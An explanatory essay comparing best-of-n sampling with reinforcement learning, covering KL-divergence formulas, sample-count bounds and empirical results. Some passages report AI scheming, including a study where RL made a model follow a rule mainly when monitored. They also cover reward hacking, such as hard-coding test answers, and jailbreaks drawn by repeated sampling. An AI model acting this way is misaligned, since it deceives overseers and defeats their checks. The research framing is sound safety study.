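# Best-of-n sampling: its exponential cost and the abilities it cannot reach

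## What is best-of-n sampling, and why consider it in place of reinforcement learning?

Best-of-n sampling gets better outputs from a language model without retraining it. A developer draws n outputs for the same prompt, ranks them with a scorer and delivers the highest-scoring one. The main alternative, reinforcement learning (RL), changes the model's weights by gradient steps to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Some researchers worry that heavy RL could produce models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, and some of them see sampling as a gentler alternative. Whether sampling could achieve the same results depends largely on how likely the model already is to produce good outputs.

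### Picking from a distribution

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So a model with fixed weights, given a fixed prompt, defines a single probability distribution over everything it might write. Two runs on the same prompt can give different outputs because each is a separate draw from that distribution.

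Best-of-n leaves that distribution unchanged and selects among samples from it. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives the algorithm in three steps: draw n independent responses, score each one, and return the response with the highest score. The scorer is often a reward model, a second network that developers train to predict which outputs people will prefer. For code or mathematics, it can be a verifier, which is anything that judges whether an output is correct, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a learned scorer or a person.

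The samples come from the base model, which here means the model before the RL under discussion. Developers have often already fine-tuned it on human demonstrations, so that it can at least follow the format of the task.

If the base model solves a coding problem 10% of the time, its pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.10. Pass@k, also known as coverage, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, whether or not anyone can tell which. With independent attempts, pass@k for this problem is 1 − 0.9^k, which gives 65% for ten attempts. If the developer has a test suite that never errs, best-of-10 also delivers a working program 65% of the time, because the tests identify a working program whenever there is one among the ten. With a worse verifier, pass@10 is still 65%, but the user receives a working program less often.

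With RL, the model attempts the same problem many times, the tests supply a reward, and each gradient step adjusts the weights to make programs like the passing ones more likely. If training goes well, the model solves the problem on nearly every first try, so each later request requires generating only one program instead of ten. The developer must first spend compute on training. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used about 320 GPU-days (one graphics chip running for 320 days, or the equivalent) to fine-tune a model of 6.7 billion parameters with RL. The model uses the same weights for everything else it writes, so training on one task can alter its behavior on others.

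### How far has the distribution moved?

To compare the two methods we need a measure of how much each has changed what comes out. The standard one is the KL divergence. If p is the base model's distribution over outputs and q is the new one, then

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / p(y)],

with the sum running over all outputs y. In words: draw an output from the new distribution, ask how many times more likely it has become, take the natural logarithm, and average. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If nothing has changed, the KL divergence is zero.

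Now suppose we want the coding problem solved every time. The cheapest way to get there is to drop the failing programs and scale up each working program tenfold, keeping the working programs in their old proportions. Every output that remains is then ten times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. No distribution that always succeeds can do it for less. Write p* for the base distribution restricted to working programs. Then for any q that always succeeds,

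KL(q ‖ p) = ln 10 + KL(q ‖ p*),

and the last term is never negative. It is the extra price of favoring some working programs over others, say those with tidy comments. Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao of OpenAI, in a 2022 post on the mathematics of optimizing a stand-in objective, treat the KL divergence as the amount of optimization a method has applied. They give the general version of the result: if you sample until an output lands in some accepted set, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the chance that one sample lands there.

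Best-of-n approaches the 2.3 nats from below. These are the exact figures for the example, assuming perfect tests and a random choice among programs that tie:

| Samples drawn (n) | Chance of delivering a working program | KL divergence from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.89 |
| 22 | 90% | 1.76 |
| 44 | 99% | 2.23 |

A problem that the base model solves one time in ten is an easy case for best-of-n. Hilton and Gao say the method's main limitation is that the divergence from the base model grows only logarithmically with n, which makes it suitable for small amounts of optimization.

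In theory, RL can produce the same distribution as best-of-n sampling. Developers commonly train the model to maximize its reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. As Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) recall in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, the exact solution to this problem gives each output a new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is its reward. In the coding example, if the reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, setting β to about 0.35 raises the pass rate to 65% and keeps the working programs in their old proportions, which is exactly the best-of-10 distribution. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, prove a more general result, that best-of-n is essentially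 equivalent to what RL from human feedback learns under a suitable rescaling of the reward.

The equivalence holds for the ideal solution, which real gradient descent may not reach. Still, it implies that sampling could be safer than RL for two separate reasons. Sampling typically changes the model's outputs less, and it leaves the weights unchanged no matter how much the outputs change.

### Two uses under one name

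People use best-of-n in two settings, and the difference between them matters a good deal for safety. In the first, the developer samples several responses to a user, scores them and delivers the best one, which leaves the model unchanged. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes best-of-n as a method that "requires no additional training, but instead uses more inference-time compute", meaning more computation when the model answers.

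The other use is making training data. The developer samples many outputs for each of many prompts, keeps the best and fine-tunes the model on them. *BrowserAgent* (2025), a paper on web-browsing agents, uses this method, which is usually called rejection sampling fine-tuning. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta did something similar with Llama 2. Several groups have since worked on distilling best-of-n into new models, so that one sample from the new model is about as good as the best of many from the old. Nakano and colleagues, however, use "rejection sampling" to mean selecting the best output when answering, without fine-tuning.

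Training a model on its best samples changes its weights. A developer who avoided RL because gradient steps might affect the model's motives would have to consider these gradient steps too. The simple safety argument for sampling applies only when it is used to answer questions.

### From summaries to test-time compute

Both early projects came from OpenAI. Stiennon and colleagues wanted a model that would write good short summaries of Reddit posts. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons between pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on them, and then used RL, with a KL penalty, to train a summarizer against the reward model. They also used best-of-n as a sideline, drawing between 8 and 512 summaries from a model trained without RL and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. They called the result a "mildly optimized policy requiring no training". Human labelers compared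 some of these summaries, and their comparisons helped train later reward models.

"Mildly" was a fair description, since by their calculation best-of-512 was 5.2 nats from the model it sampled from, while the two final RL-trained summarizers were 14 and 18 nats from their starting models.

A year later, best-of-n was the main method in WebGPT. Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on human demonstrations to answer questions by searching the web and quoting sources. They then drew 4, 16 or 64 answers per question, depending on model size, and kept the one a reward model scored highest. With 64 answers from the largest model, people preferred the selected answer to a human demonstrator's 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time. Adding RL to best-of-n helped little, so they left it out of their main models.

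Huang and colleagues count best-of-n among the most common methods of using computation at answering time, and add that developers of frontier models also use it throughout post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. Its best-known weakness is reward hacking. If the scorer is imperfect, a larger n makes it more likely that the chosen output scores well for a bad reason, such as a program that hard-codes the answers to the tests. This can happen without any change to the model's weights. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy first rose with n and then fell. *From Curiosity to Caution*, a 2026 conference paper, addresses the problem by lowering the scores of unfamiliar outputs.

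### The hope that weaker optimization is safer

Scheming is behaving well in training or testing in order to pursue other goals later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the word more narrowly, for models that perform well in training as a way to gain power. He estimated about a 25% chance that standard training on long, real-world tasks would make a capable, goal-directed model behave well in substantial part to gain power. He argues that if good performance is a route to power, many goals would motivate it, and training might produce one of them by chance. Or gradient descent might push a model towards such a goal because doing so is an easy way to raise its score.

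Either way, the problem comes from using reward to update the model's weights. Best-of-n doesn't update them when it answers a user, which is the simplest reason to hope it avoids the problem. Another reason to consider it is that more RL may be worse than less. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, a post on training dynamics, a greater diversity of RL tasks makes reasoning about reward itself more likely to dominate. Such reasoning is distinct from scheming but related to it, which is worrying.

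Some experimental evidence also supports this. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave an open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, a set of individually harmless traits, including a goal of maximizing help to all users over time and a habit of treating rules as means to an end. They then ran RL in three settings where a business rule made the model less helpful, rewarding it for good work and for following the rule. They rewarded only monitored episodes, so following the rule only when monitored earned as much as always following it. Before RL, the model followed the rule more often when monitored, by 1 to 18 percentage points depending on the setting. After RL, the gap was 43 to 95 points. A control model without the implanted traits mostly did not respond this way, so RL seems to have amplified an existing disposition. Best-of-n sampling would avoid the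 amplification but leave the disposition in place.

Some people are less worried about RL. The post *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* cites models like DeepSeek-R1, whose written reasoning showed no trace of scheming in ordinary training environments. Carlsmith himself leans towards training that pushes hard, because it at least gives developers more confidence about what sort of model they will get. He considers it wishful thinking to rely on loose training to produce good goals.

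In the comments on Buck Shlegeris's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022), where RLHF is RL from human feedback, David Dalrymple (davidad) argued that filtering a model's outputs is safer than RL. In human writing, text that looks well reasoned tends to be well reasoned. He thought filtering keeps that correlation, while RL puts pressure on the model to break it. Shlegeris was not convinced that RL with a KL penalty would do worse than best-of-n. Erik Jenner wondered whether filtering only seems safer because people almost never filter hard enough for human raters to score the outputs as highly as a fine-tuned model's. He suspected that filtering that hard is computationally intractable.

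If Jenner is right, the same limit may make sampling both safer and weaker than RL. That weakness would matter, because developers gain a lot from RL. Microsoft AI (2026), for example, credits its RL recipe with sustained, log-linear gains in performance, which means roughly equal improvements each time the training effort doubles. Whether sampling can still be useful enough depends first on how many samples it takes to move a given distance from the base model.

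## Why does the number of samples grow exponentially?

Best-of-n sampling needs at least about e^(d+1) samples to reach a KL divergence of d nats from the base model, so each further nat multiplies the number of samples needed by about 2.7. This is because choosing among n samples can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the base model, and KL divergence measures that increase on a logarithmic scale.

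### The formula, step by step

Suppose for now that no two outputs for a given prompt get the same score. Let F(s) be the probability that one sample from the base model scores s or lower. The best of n samples scores s or lower only if all n of them do, and because the samples are independent, the chance of that is F(s)^n. With ten samples, for example, the chance that the best one falls in the bottom 90% of the base model's outputs is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

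Percentiles are easier to work with here than raw scores. Let u = F(s), so that an output at the 90th percentile has u = 0.9. A single sample is equally likely to land at any percentile, so its probability density is 1 between 0 and 1. The best of n samples has the cumulative distribution u^n, and differentiating gives its density, n·u^(n−1). Best-of-n therefore makes an output at percentile u n·u^(n−1) times as likely as it is in a single sample, or n·F(s)^(n−1) in terms of scores. For n = 10, the best outputs become ten times as likely and the median output about a fiftieth as likely. Outputs above about the 77th percentile become more likely, and those below it become less likely.

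The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the outputs that best-of-n delivers. With integrals running from 0 to 1,

KL = ∫ n·u^(n−1) · ln[n·u^(n−1)] du = ln n + (n − 1) · ∫ n·u^(n−1) · ln u du.

Integration by parts reduces the last integral to −1/n, which leaves

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For ten samples, this is 2.30 − 0.90, or 1.40 nats. Hilton and Gao, who give the formula in their OpenAI post, note that a naive guess would be ln n, since best-of-n roughly takes the top 1/n of the distribution. A method that always returned an output from the top 1/n would move ln n nats. Best-of-n moves up to one nat less because, when n is large, about 37% of batches contain no output from the top 1/n.

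For large n the fraction (n − 1)/n is almost 1, so a distance of d nats takes n ≈ e^(d+1) samples.

| Distance from the base model (nats) | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 |
| 3 | 54 |
| 5 | 400 |
| 10 | 60,000 |
| 20 | 1.3 billion |

If each sample were 1,000 tokens long, the last row would mean generating 1.3 trillion tokens to deliver one answer. Even reaching 10 nats, a typical distance for OpenAI's RL runs on summarization, takes a lot of computation. Doubling the number of samples never adds more than 0.69 nats. Stiennon and colleagues used up to best-of-2,048 to test how their scorers held up under strong optimization, and described the method as an "(inefficient) optimization technique". By the formula, going from 512 samples to 2,048 added only 1.4 nats.

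### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Hilton and Gao stated the formula on the condition that no single output has a positive probability. Text from a language model never quite meets this condition, because every possible answer has a positive probability, which can be large for a short answer. Many papers still treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound and that the true KL divergence can be far lower.

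Their counterexample is a model with two possible outputs, each with probability 1/2, of which the scorer prefers one. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 2^(−n). The exact divergence is

KL = ln 2 − h(2^(−n)), where h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x).

At n = 2 the true value is 0.13 nats, while the formula gives 0.19. At n = 10 the values are 0.69 and 1.40, and at n = 1,000 they are 0.69 and 5.91. The true value never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693, because the better output starts with a probability of 1/2 and more sampling can at most double that to 1.

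The derivation goes wrong here because the better output occupies every percentile from 0.5 to 1. As n grows, the winning percentile moves closer to 1, which increases the formula's value even though every percentile in that range corresponds to the same output. Merging outcomes can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, used this principle to prove the upper bound a second way. His proof also covers scorers that give many outputs the same score, which the earlier proof excluded. He found that the formula is exact when scores vary continuously and each score belongs to a single output.

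The formula assumes that samples rarely tie, but a test suite gives only two scores, so ties are common. For 44 samples in the coding example, the formula gives 2.81 nats. The true figure is 2.23, and it can never exceed 2.30, however many different working programs there are.

When every output has its own score, the size of the formula's error depends on how often the same output turns up twice. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. For long answers this is usually tiny. If every answer has at least 300 tokens and no token ever has more than a 90% chance of coming next, no complete answer has a probability above about 2 in 100 trillion. Even with 60,000 samples, the formula is then off by less than a thousandth of a nat. The error can be much larger for short factual answers. When the team tried Google's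 Gemma 9B on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already noticeably too high at around 20 samples.

Between these extremes the divergence can rise in steps. In another of their examples, a model has five possible outputs. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. The KL divergence climbs to about 1.4 nats within a few dozen samples, by which point best-of-n almost always returns the second-best output. It then stays nearly flat until n approaches 10,000 and the best output starts to appear, and it ends at 9.2 nats. Someone who stopped at 100 samples would see almost no benefit from the last 50 and might wrongly conclude that the model could not produce anything better.

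So a given KL divergence requires a number of samples exponential in that divergence, but that number may not be sufficient. Reaching 10 nats always takes at least about 60,000 samples. With a lumpy distribution it may take more, and with the two-output model no number of samples is enough. The two-output model doesn't need to move that far, since it gives the right answer almost every time after moving only 0.69 nats. The correction makes best-of-n look slightly better, because published curves of reward against KL divergence that relied on the formula overstated how far the method had moved. Two papers from 2026 adopt the correction. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues) presents the formula as an upper bound that is tight under some assumptions, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* also uses it as a bound.

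### A limit on any way of choosing

There is a simpler way to see the limit, and it needs neither scores nor logarithms. Let A be any set of outputs, such as all correct proofs of a theorem. Best-of-n can return something in A only if at least one of the n samples falls in A. The chance of that is at most the sum of the n separate chances, so

P(best-of-n returns something in A) ≤ n × P(one sample falls in A).

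If the base model writes a correct proof one time in a million, then 1,000 samples yield one at most 0.1% of the time. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, prove the bound for every rule for choosing among the samples, including rules that compare all n samples, use randomness or have access to the right answer. A better reward model can help find a good sample in the batch, but it can't make the batch more likely to contain one.

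The bound also limits how much KL divergence a better selection rule could gain. If no output becomes more than n times as likely, the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the increase, is at most ln n. Aminian and colleagues derive the same limit in a different way. When the formula is exact, best-of-n is already within one nat of this limit, so a better rule could cut the number of samples by a factor of 2.7 at most.

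The bound also gives some reason to think sampling is safer than RL. If the base model would sabotage a program one time in a billion, best-of-1,000 delivers a sabotaged program at most one time in a million, even if the scorer gives sabotage the highest score. Gradient descent has no such guarantee. But the protection weakens as the base rate rises. If the base model does something 1% of the time, the bound allows best-of-100 to do it every time, and Beirami and colleagues point out that attackers have used best-of-n to jailbreak models by drawing samples until one breaks the rules.

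For a task with a reliable verifier, best-of-n succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is pass@1. To raise that to 1 − δ, a developer needs

n = ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − p)) ≈ ln(1/δ) / p,

where the approximation is good for small p.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Samples for 90% success | Samples for 99% | Samples for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 459 | 688 |
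| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million | 4.6 million | 6.9 million |

Cutting the chance that every sample fails from 10% to 0.1% only triples the number of samples needed, but a task that the base model solves one-tenth as often needs about ten times as many.

The number of samples in the table is proportional to 1/p, and 1/p is e raised to the minimum KL divergence from the original model, ln(1/p) nats, needed to always succeed. The success probability p also tends to shrink exponentially as tasks get longer, because the probabilities of successive steps multiply. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, p is about one in a million.

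A developer with a verifier doesn't have to fix n in advance and can instead keep sampling until an output passes, a method Beirami and colleagues also analyze. It takes 1/p attempts on average. If the aim is to raise the reward, it uses computation more efficiently than best-of-n because it stops at the first success. But the average number of attempts still grows exponentially, and some requests take far more than the average. When p is 1 in 1,000, one request in a hundred takes more than 4,600 attempts.

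### How slowly the best score rises

Many scorers give a grade instead of a pass or fail. Suppose the scores of the base model's outputs follow a normal distribution. The table shows how many standard deviations above the mean the best of n samples is expected to score. The next column gives Mroueh's upper bound, and the last gives the highest possible chance that the best of n beats one fresh sample from the base model.

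| Samples | Expected best score | Mroueh's ceiling | Highest chance of beating one fresh sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 91% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 99.9% |

The first ten samples raise the average score by 1.5 standard deviations, the next 90 add one more, and the next 900 add only 0.7. Mroueh proves a limit that explains this slowdown. If scores under the base model have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a method whose output distribution has a KL divergence of d nats from the base model can raise the average score by at most σ√(2d). Doubling this maximum gain therefore takes four times the KL divergence. A gain of 3 standard deviations requires at least 4.5 nats, which best-of-n can't reach with fewer than about 245 samples. A gain of 6 requires at least 18 nats, or about 180 million samples. The limit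 also applies to RL, since the proof covers any method of changing the distribution, but only best-of-n has to multiply its number of samples for each additional nat.

How severe this is depends on the upper tail of the score distribution. If scores followed an exponential distribution, whose upper tail is much heavier than a normal distribution's, the best of 1,000 samples would be about 6.5 standard deviations above the mean, and every tenfold increase in n would add another 2.3. A developer would have to look at the actual scores to know which case applies, and the top of the distribution, which matters most, is the hardest part to measure because few samples land there.

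The last column of the table shows why best-of-n can look so strong in practice with modest n. Beirami and colleagues prove that the best of n samples beats a fresh sample with probability at most n/(n + 1). If we draw n + 1 samples and set one aside at random, the overall best is among the other n with probability n/(n + 1). By this measure, there is almost nothing left to gain after 100 samples. An evaluation that only compares pairs of answers can therefore make best-of-n seem almost perfect while its answers still score far below what the developer wants.

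### The general theorems

Statisticians had already found the same exponential in importance sampling, which estimates an average under a target distribution using samples from a base distribution. For example, it can estimate the average length of an RL-trained model's answers using only samples from the base model. It weights each sample by its density ratio, which is how many times more likely the sample is under the target than under the base. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, show that in many cases about e^KL samples are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, where KL is the divergence of the target from the base.

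Intuitively, a typical output of the target is about e^KL times rarer under the base model. With far fewer than e^KL samples, none of the outputs that make up most of the target's probability has appeared. The samples drawn all have small weights, so the estimate is wrong even for the constant 1.

This argument assumes that the logarithm of the density ratio is usually close to its average, and the theorem makes "close" precise. If the logarithm usually stays within s nats of its average, the required number of samples lies between roughly e^(KL−s) and e^(KL+s), up to a constant multiplying s. So e^KL is a good estimate of this number on a logarithmic scale when s is small compared with the KL divergence, but the theorem gives little information when s is large.

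Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the exponential growth with binomial distributions. Take a base model that makes 100 independent yes-or-no choices and gets each one right half the time, and a target that gets each one right 90% of the time. Each choice adds 0.37 nats to the KL divergence, for a total of 37, and the logarithm of the ratio of the target's probability to the base model's varies by about 7 nats around that total. Importance sampling would need something like 10^16 samples, give or take a few powers of ten. With 200 choices, the exponent doubles. But the KL divergence doesn't always grow in proportion to the size of the problem. In another of their examples, random paths across a square grid, it grows only as half the logarithm of the grid's side, so the number of samples grows as the square root of the side, which is feasible.

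Importance sampling estimates averages, while best-of-n has to return a single output. Block and Polyanskiy study a problem closer to best-of-n, that of picking one of n samples from the base so that it looks like a draw from the target. They measure the mismatch between the selected sample's distribution and the target by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

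The problem is easy if no density ratio exceeds some number M. Rejection sampling, which John von Neumann published in 1951, accepts each sample with probability equal to its density ratio divided by M, so accepted samples follow the target distribution exactly. Each sample has a 1/M chance of acceptance, so M·ln(1/δ) samples are enough to get one with probability 1 − δ. If the target is the base model restricted to its correct answers, every correct answer has a density ratio of 1/p, so M is 1/p and the number of samples is ln(1/δ)/p, as before.

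Without such an M, the number of samples needed can be much larger than e^KL. Block and Polyanskiy prove that about e^(KL/ε) samples, up to constant factors in the exponent, are enough to get within ε of the target in total variation, and that for some pairs of distributions no selection rule can do much better. At ε = 0.05, a KL divergence of one nat could then require e^20 samples, or nearly 500 million.

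Their worst case is easy to reproduce with the n-times bound. Suppose that the base model gives a particular brilliant answer one time in 20 million, and that the target gives it 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base. The target's KL divergence from the base is only 1.4 nats, and best-of-n diverges from the base by the same amount with about ten samples. Yet even a million samples raise the probability of the brilliant answer to at most 5%, half of the target's 10%. The KL divergence is small because it is an average over the target's outputs, 90% of which are ordinary and contribute almost nothing.

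The two theorems give different sample counts because they make different assumptions. Chatterjee and Diaconis get e^KL by assuming that nearly all of the target's outputs are about equally rare under the base. Block and Polyanskiy drop that assumption, which leads to the extra 1/ε in their exponent. Their rejection sampler also needs the density ratio of every sample, whereas a developer usually has only a scorer. The lower bound holds whether or not the developer knows these ratios.

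An imperfect scorer also makes rare outputs harder to exploit, and no number of samples can fix this. Huang and colleagues measure how well the base covers a target by C, the average density ratio over the target's outputs. For a target that restricts the base to its correct answers, C is 1/p. They prove that for any method of choosing among samples, there are cases in which the true reward falls short of the target's by at least a quarter of √(C·e²), where e² is the scorer's mean squared error on the base model's outputs. With C = 10,000 and a mean squared error of 0.0001, the shortfall can be 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is possible because a scorer can be badly wrong about the outputs the developer is looking for, which appear one time in 10,000, and still have a tiny average error.

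Worst-case bounds may overstate how many samples real models need. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole distribution of density ratios instead of the average logarithm. For a given N, it considers the share of the target's outputs that are at least N times as likely under the target as under the base. With a perfect pass-or-fail scorer and on the order of N samples, best-of-n's success rate is lower than the target's by at most about that share. The e^(KL/ε) rule follows from this as a worst case, but the KL divergence can be enormous even when the share is small. In one of the paper's examples, a model learns from a data distribution in which some output is very rare, say 1 in 1,000, and never appears in the training set. The model gives that output probability zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite, but sampling from the model still misses only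 a thousandth of the data distribution.

Chen and colleagues found something similar when they trained models on graph-reasoning problems of different lengths. The KL divergence between the data and the trained model grew in proportion to length, so under the worst-case rule, the number of samples needed would grow exponentially with length. But the share of poorly covered outputs didn't grow with length, and best-of-n continued to succeed.

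## Does a large KL divergence mean an ability that sampling cannot reach?

A large KL divergence does not mean that sampling cannot reach an ability. If RL moved a model d nats, reproducing its whole distribution of outputs by sampling from the base model can take about e^d samples. But a developer without RL may need far fewer to do as well, because developers usually want one correct answer, and the base model may already produce one fairly often.

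### Ten nats against three

Hilton and Gao's OpenAI post contains evidence on both sides. On tasks such as summarization, RL typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true quality of the outputs began to fall. Measured by KL divergence, that is equivalent to best-of-n with about 60,000 samples.

The same post also mentions WebGPT, where best-of-64 beat RL with a KL divergence of only about 3.2 nats from the starting model. Nakano and colleagues compared both methods with that starting model, which had learned only from human demonstrations. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to that model's 68% of the time, and the RL-trained model's answers 58% of the time.

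Both methods used the same reward model, and Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, none of which KL divergence measures. Best-of-64 used far more computation per question. It could also try many more websites and judge afterwards which were useful. The reward model was trained mostly on outputs from the starting model and best-of-n, which may have made it easier for RL to exploit. RL also has settings that need tuning, while best-of-n has almost none.

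Hilton and Gao remark that "not all nats are equal". The KL divergence counts every change in the probabilities of outputs, whether or not the change improves the outputs. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n's chance of beating a fresh sample from the base model, as judged by the scorer, is within one percentage point of the highest that any method could achieve at the same KL divergence. RL has no such guarantee, so its KL divergence can be much larger for the same gain.

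Their formulas also imply that a 68% preference rate would require a KL divergence of only about 0.2 nats if people ranked answers consistently and the scorer agreed with them. Most of the 3.2 nats in WebGPT therefore came from selecting for something other than human approval, such as quirks of the reward model.

### The "gold" reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared the two methods more systematically, using models from the GPT-3 family. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy, by RL or best-of-n, and measured how the gold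 score changed.

If x is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: R = x(a − b·x)

RL: R = x(a − b·ln x)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall because of reward hacking. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at x = a/(2b). For RL, the term that lowers the score grows only with the logarithm of x, so the curve bends more slowly. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

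RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same amount of damage. Each RL step begins where the previous one ended, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas in best-of-n it grew roughly with the logarithm of n. When the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and RL peaked at a higher gold score.

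Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a useful measure of progress within one method but should not be used to compare methods. A change unrelated to the reward adds KL divergence without raising either score, while a small but well-aimed change can alter behavior a lot.

### How small changes of style add up

The mismatch between KL divergence and ability is much worse for long answers, because the KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the average divergence at each token. A preference too slight to notice in any one sentence can therefore add up to a very large total.

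Suppose that at every token the base model chooses between two equally good wordings with equal probability, and that RL has taught the model to pick one of them 66% of the time. The KL divergence is then about 0.05 nats per token, or 50 nats over 1,000 tokens, which by the formula for best-of-n corresponds to about 10^22 samples. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) gives the general form: best-of-n comes close to the ideal RL solution when n is e raised to the product of the answer's length and the KL divergence per token. The exact figure could be off by several powers of ten, but no developer could draw anywhere near that many samples.

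Now suppose the answers are solutions to a math problem. The base model solves it 10% of the time, and the RL-trained model, at a KL divergence of 50 nats from the base model, solves it every time. If answers can be checked reliably, drawing 22 samples from the base model gives a 90% chance of finding a correct one.

The two numbers differ so much because only part of the divergence affects how many samples a developer needs before an answer passes. As in the earlier coding example, the divergence of a model that always succeeds has two parts. The first, which determines the number of samples, is ln(1/p), where p is the base model's chance of success. The second comes from favoring some correct answers over others. Here the first part is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and the second is 47.7 nats.

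Real RL does change style. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL and tested it on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. The trained model typically opened with "Alright, I have this problem", and its answers were about twice as long as the base model's. It wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. Some of these changes may help the model reason, but making the base model insert words like "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the full benefit of the trained model's later choices.

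### Where current RL moves a model

The example spreads the change evenly over the answer, but in measurements of recent models the change is less even. *Sparse but Critical* (Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared the next-token probabilities of base and RL-trained models given the same preceding text. The probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions with one RL method, and at more than 98% with another that held the model closer to its starting point.

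The changes that did occur were mostly small. According to *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the token an RL-trained model preferred was, on average, roughly the base model's second choice and almost always among its top five.

A few of these changes can matter a great deal. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that the KL divergence peaked within the first two tokens and then stayed small. In the open model Olmo-3-7B, RL raised the probability of an opening that consists of a period, a blank line and the word "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65, which is a KL divergence of only about 0.7 nats. Yet when the team supplied this opening to the base model, its accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of an RL-trained version. The opening has this effect because "Okay" begins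 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in one stage of Olmo's training.

On the harder AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues recovered only 35% of RL's gain by making the base model start with "Alright". They recovered about 90% by also using the RL-trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's, which happened at about 4% of positions.

Even when every change is useful, the total divergence can overstate how many samples are needed. In one experiment in *Sparse but Critical*, replacing about 38 tokens per answer raised a base model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to the RL-trained model's 25%. If each replacement added one nat of divergence, as when a token with a 37% chance becomes certain, the total would be 38 nats, which corresponds to more than 10^16 samples. But the base model was already right in 8% of its attempts, because those 38 choices are only one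 of many ways to reach a correct answer.

The size of the divergence also depends on how developers choose to train the model. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used RL recipe, drops the KL penalty because a model learning to reason at length may have to move far from its starting point. *Ring-Zero* (2026) keeps a penalty because, without one, the probabilities computed during training drifted away from those used to generate text, and the reward collapsed. Two developers could therefore train models of similar ability that are quite different distances from the base model.

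### The base model's chance of success

The probability p that one attempt by the base model succeeds is what limits sampling on a given task. Suppose RL teaches another model to prove a single hard theorem without otherwise changing its outputs. If the base model proves the theorem one time in a million, the trained model is only 13.8 nats away, compared with 50 nats for the model above. Yet matching it on the theorem with 90% reliability takes 2.3 million samples, while 22 are enough to match the 50-nat model on its problem.

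A small KL divergence shows that sampling would work. If an RL-trained model always solves a problem and is d nats from the base model on that problem, the base model's chance p of solving it in one sample must be at least e^(−d). At 3 nats, p is at least about 5%, so about 45 samples give at least a 90% chance of success. At 50 nats, the bound is about 2 in 10^22, which rules out almost nothing, so a large divergence does not show that sampling would fail.

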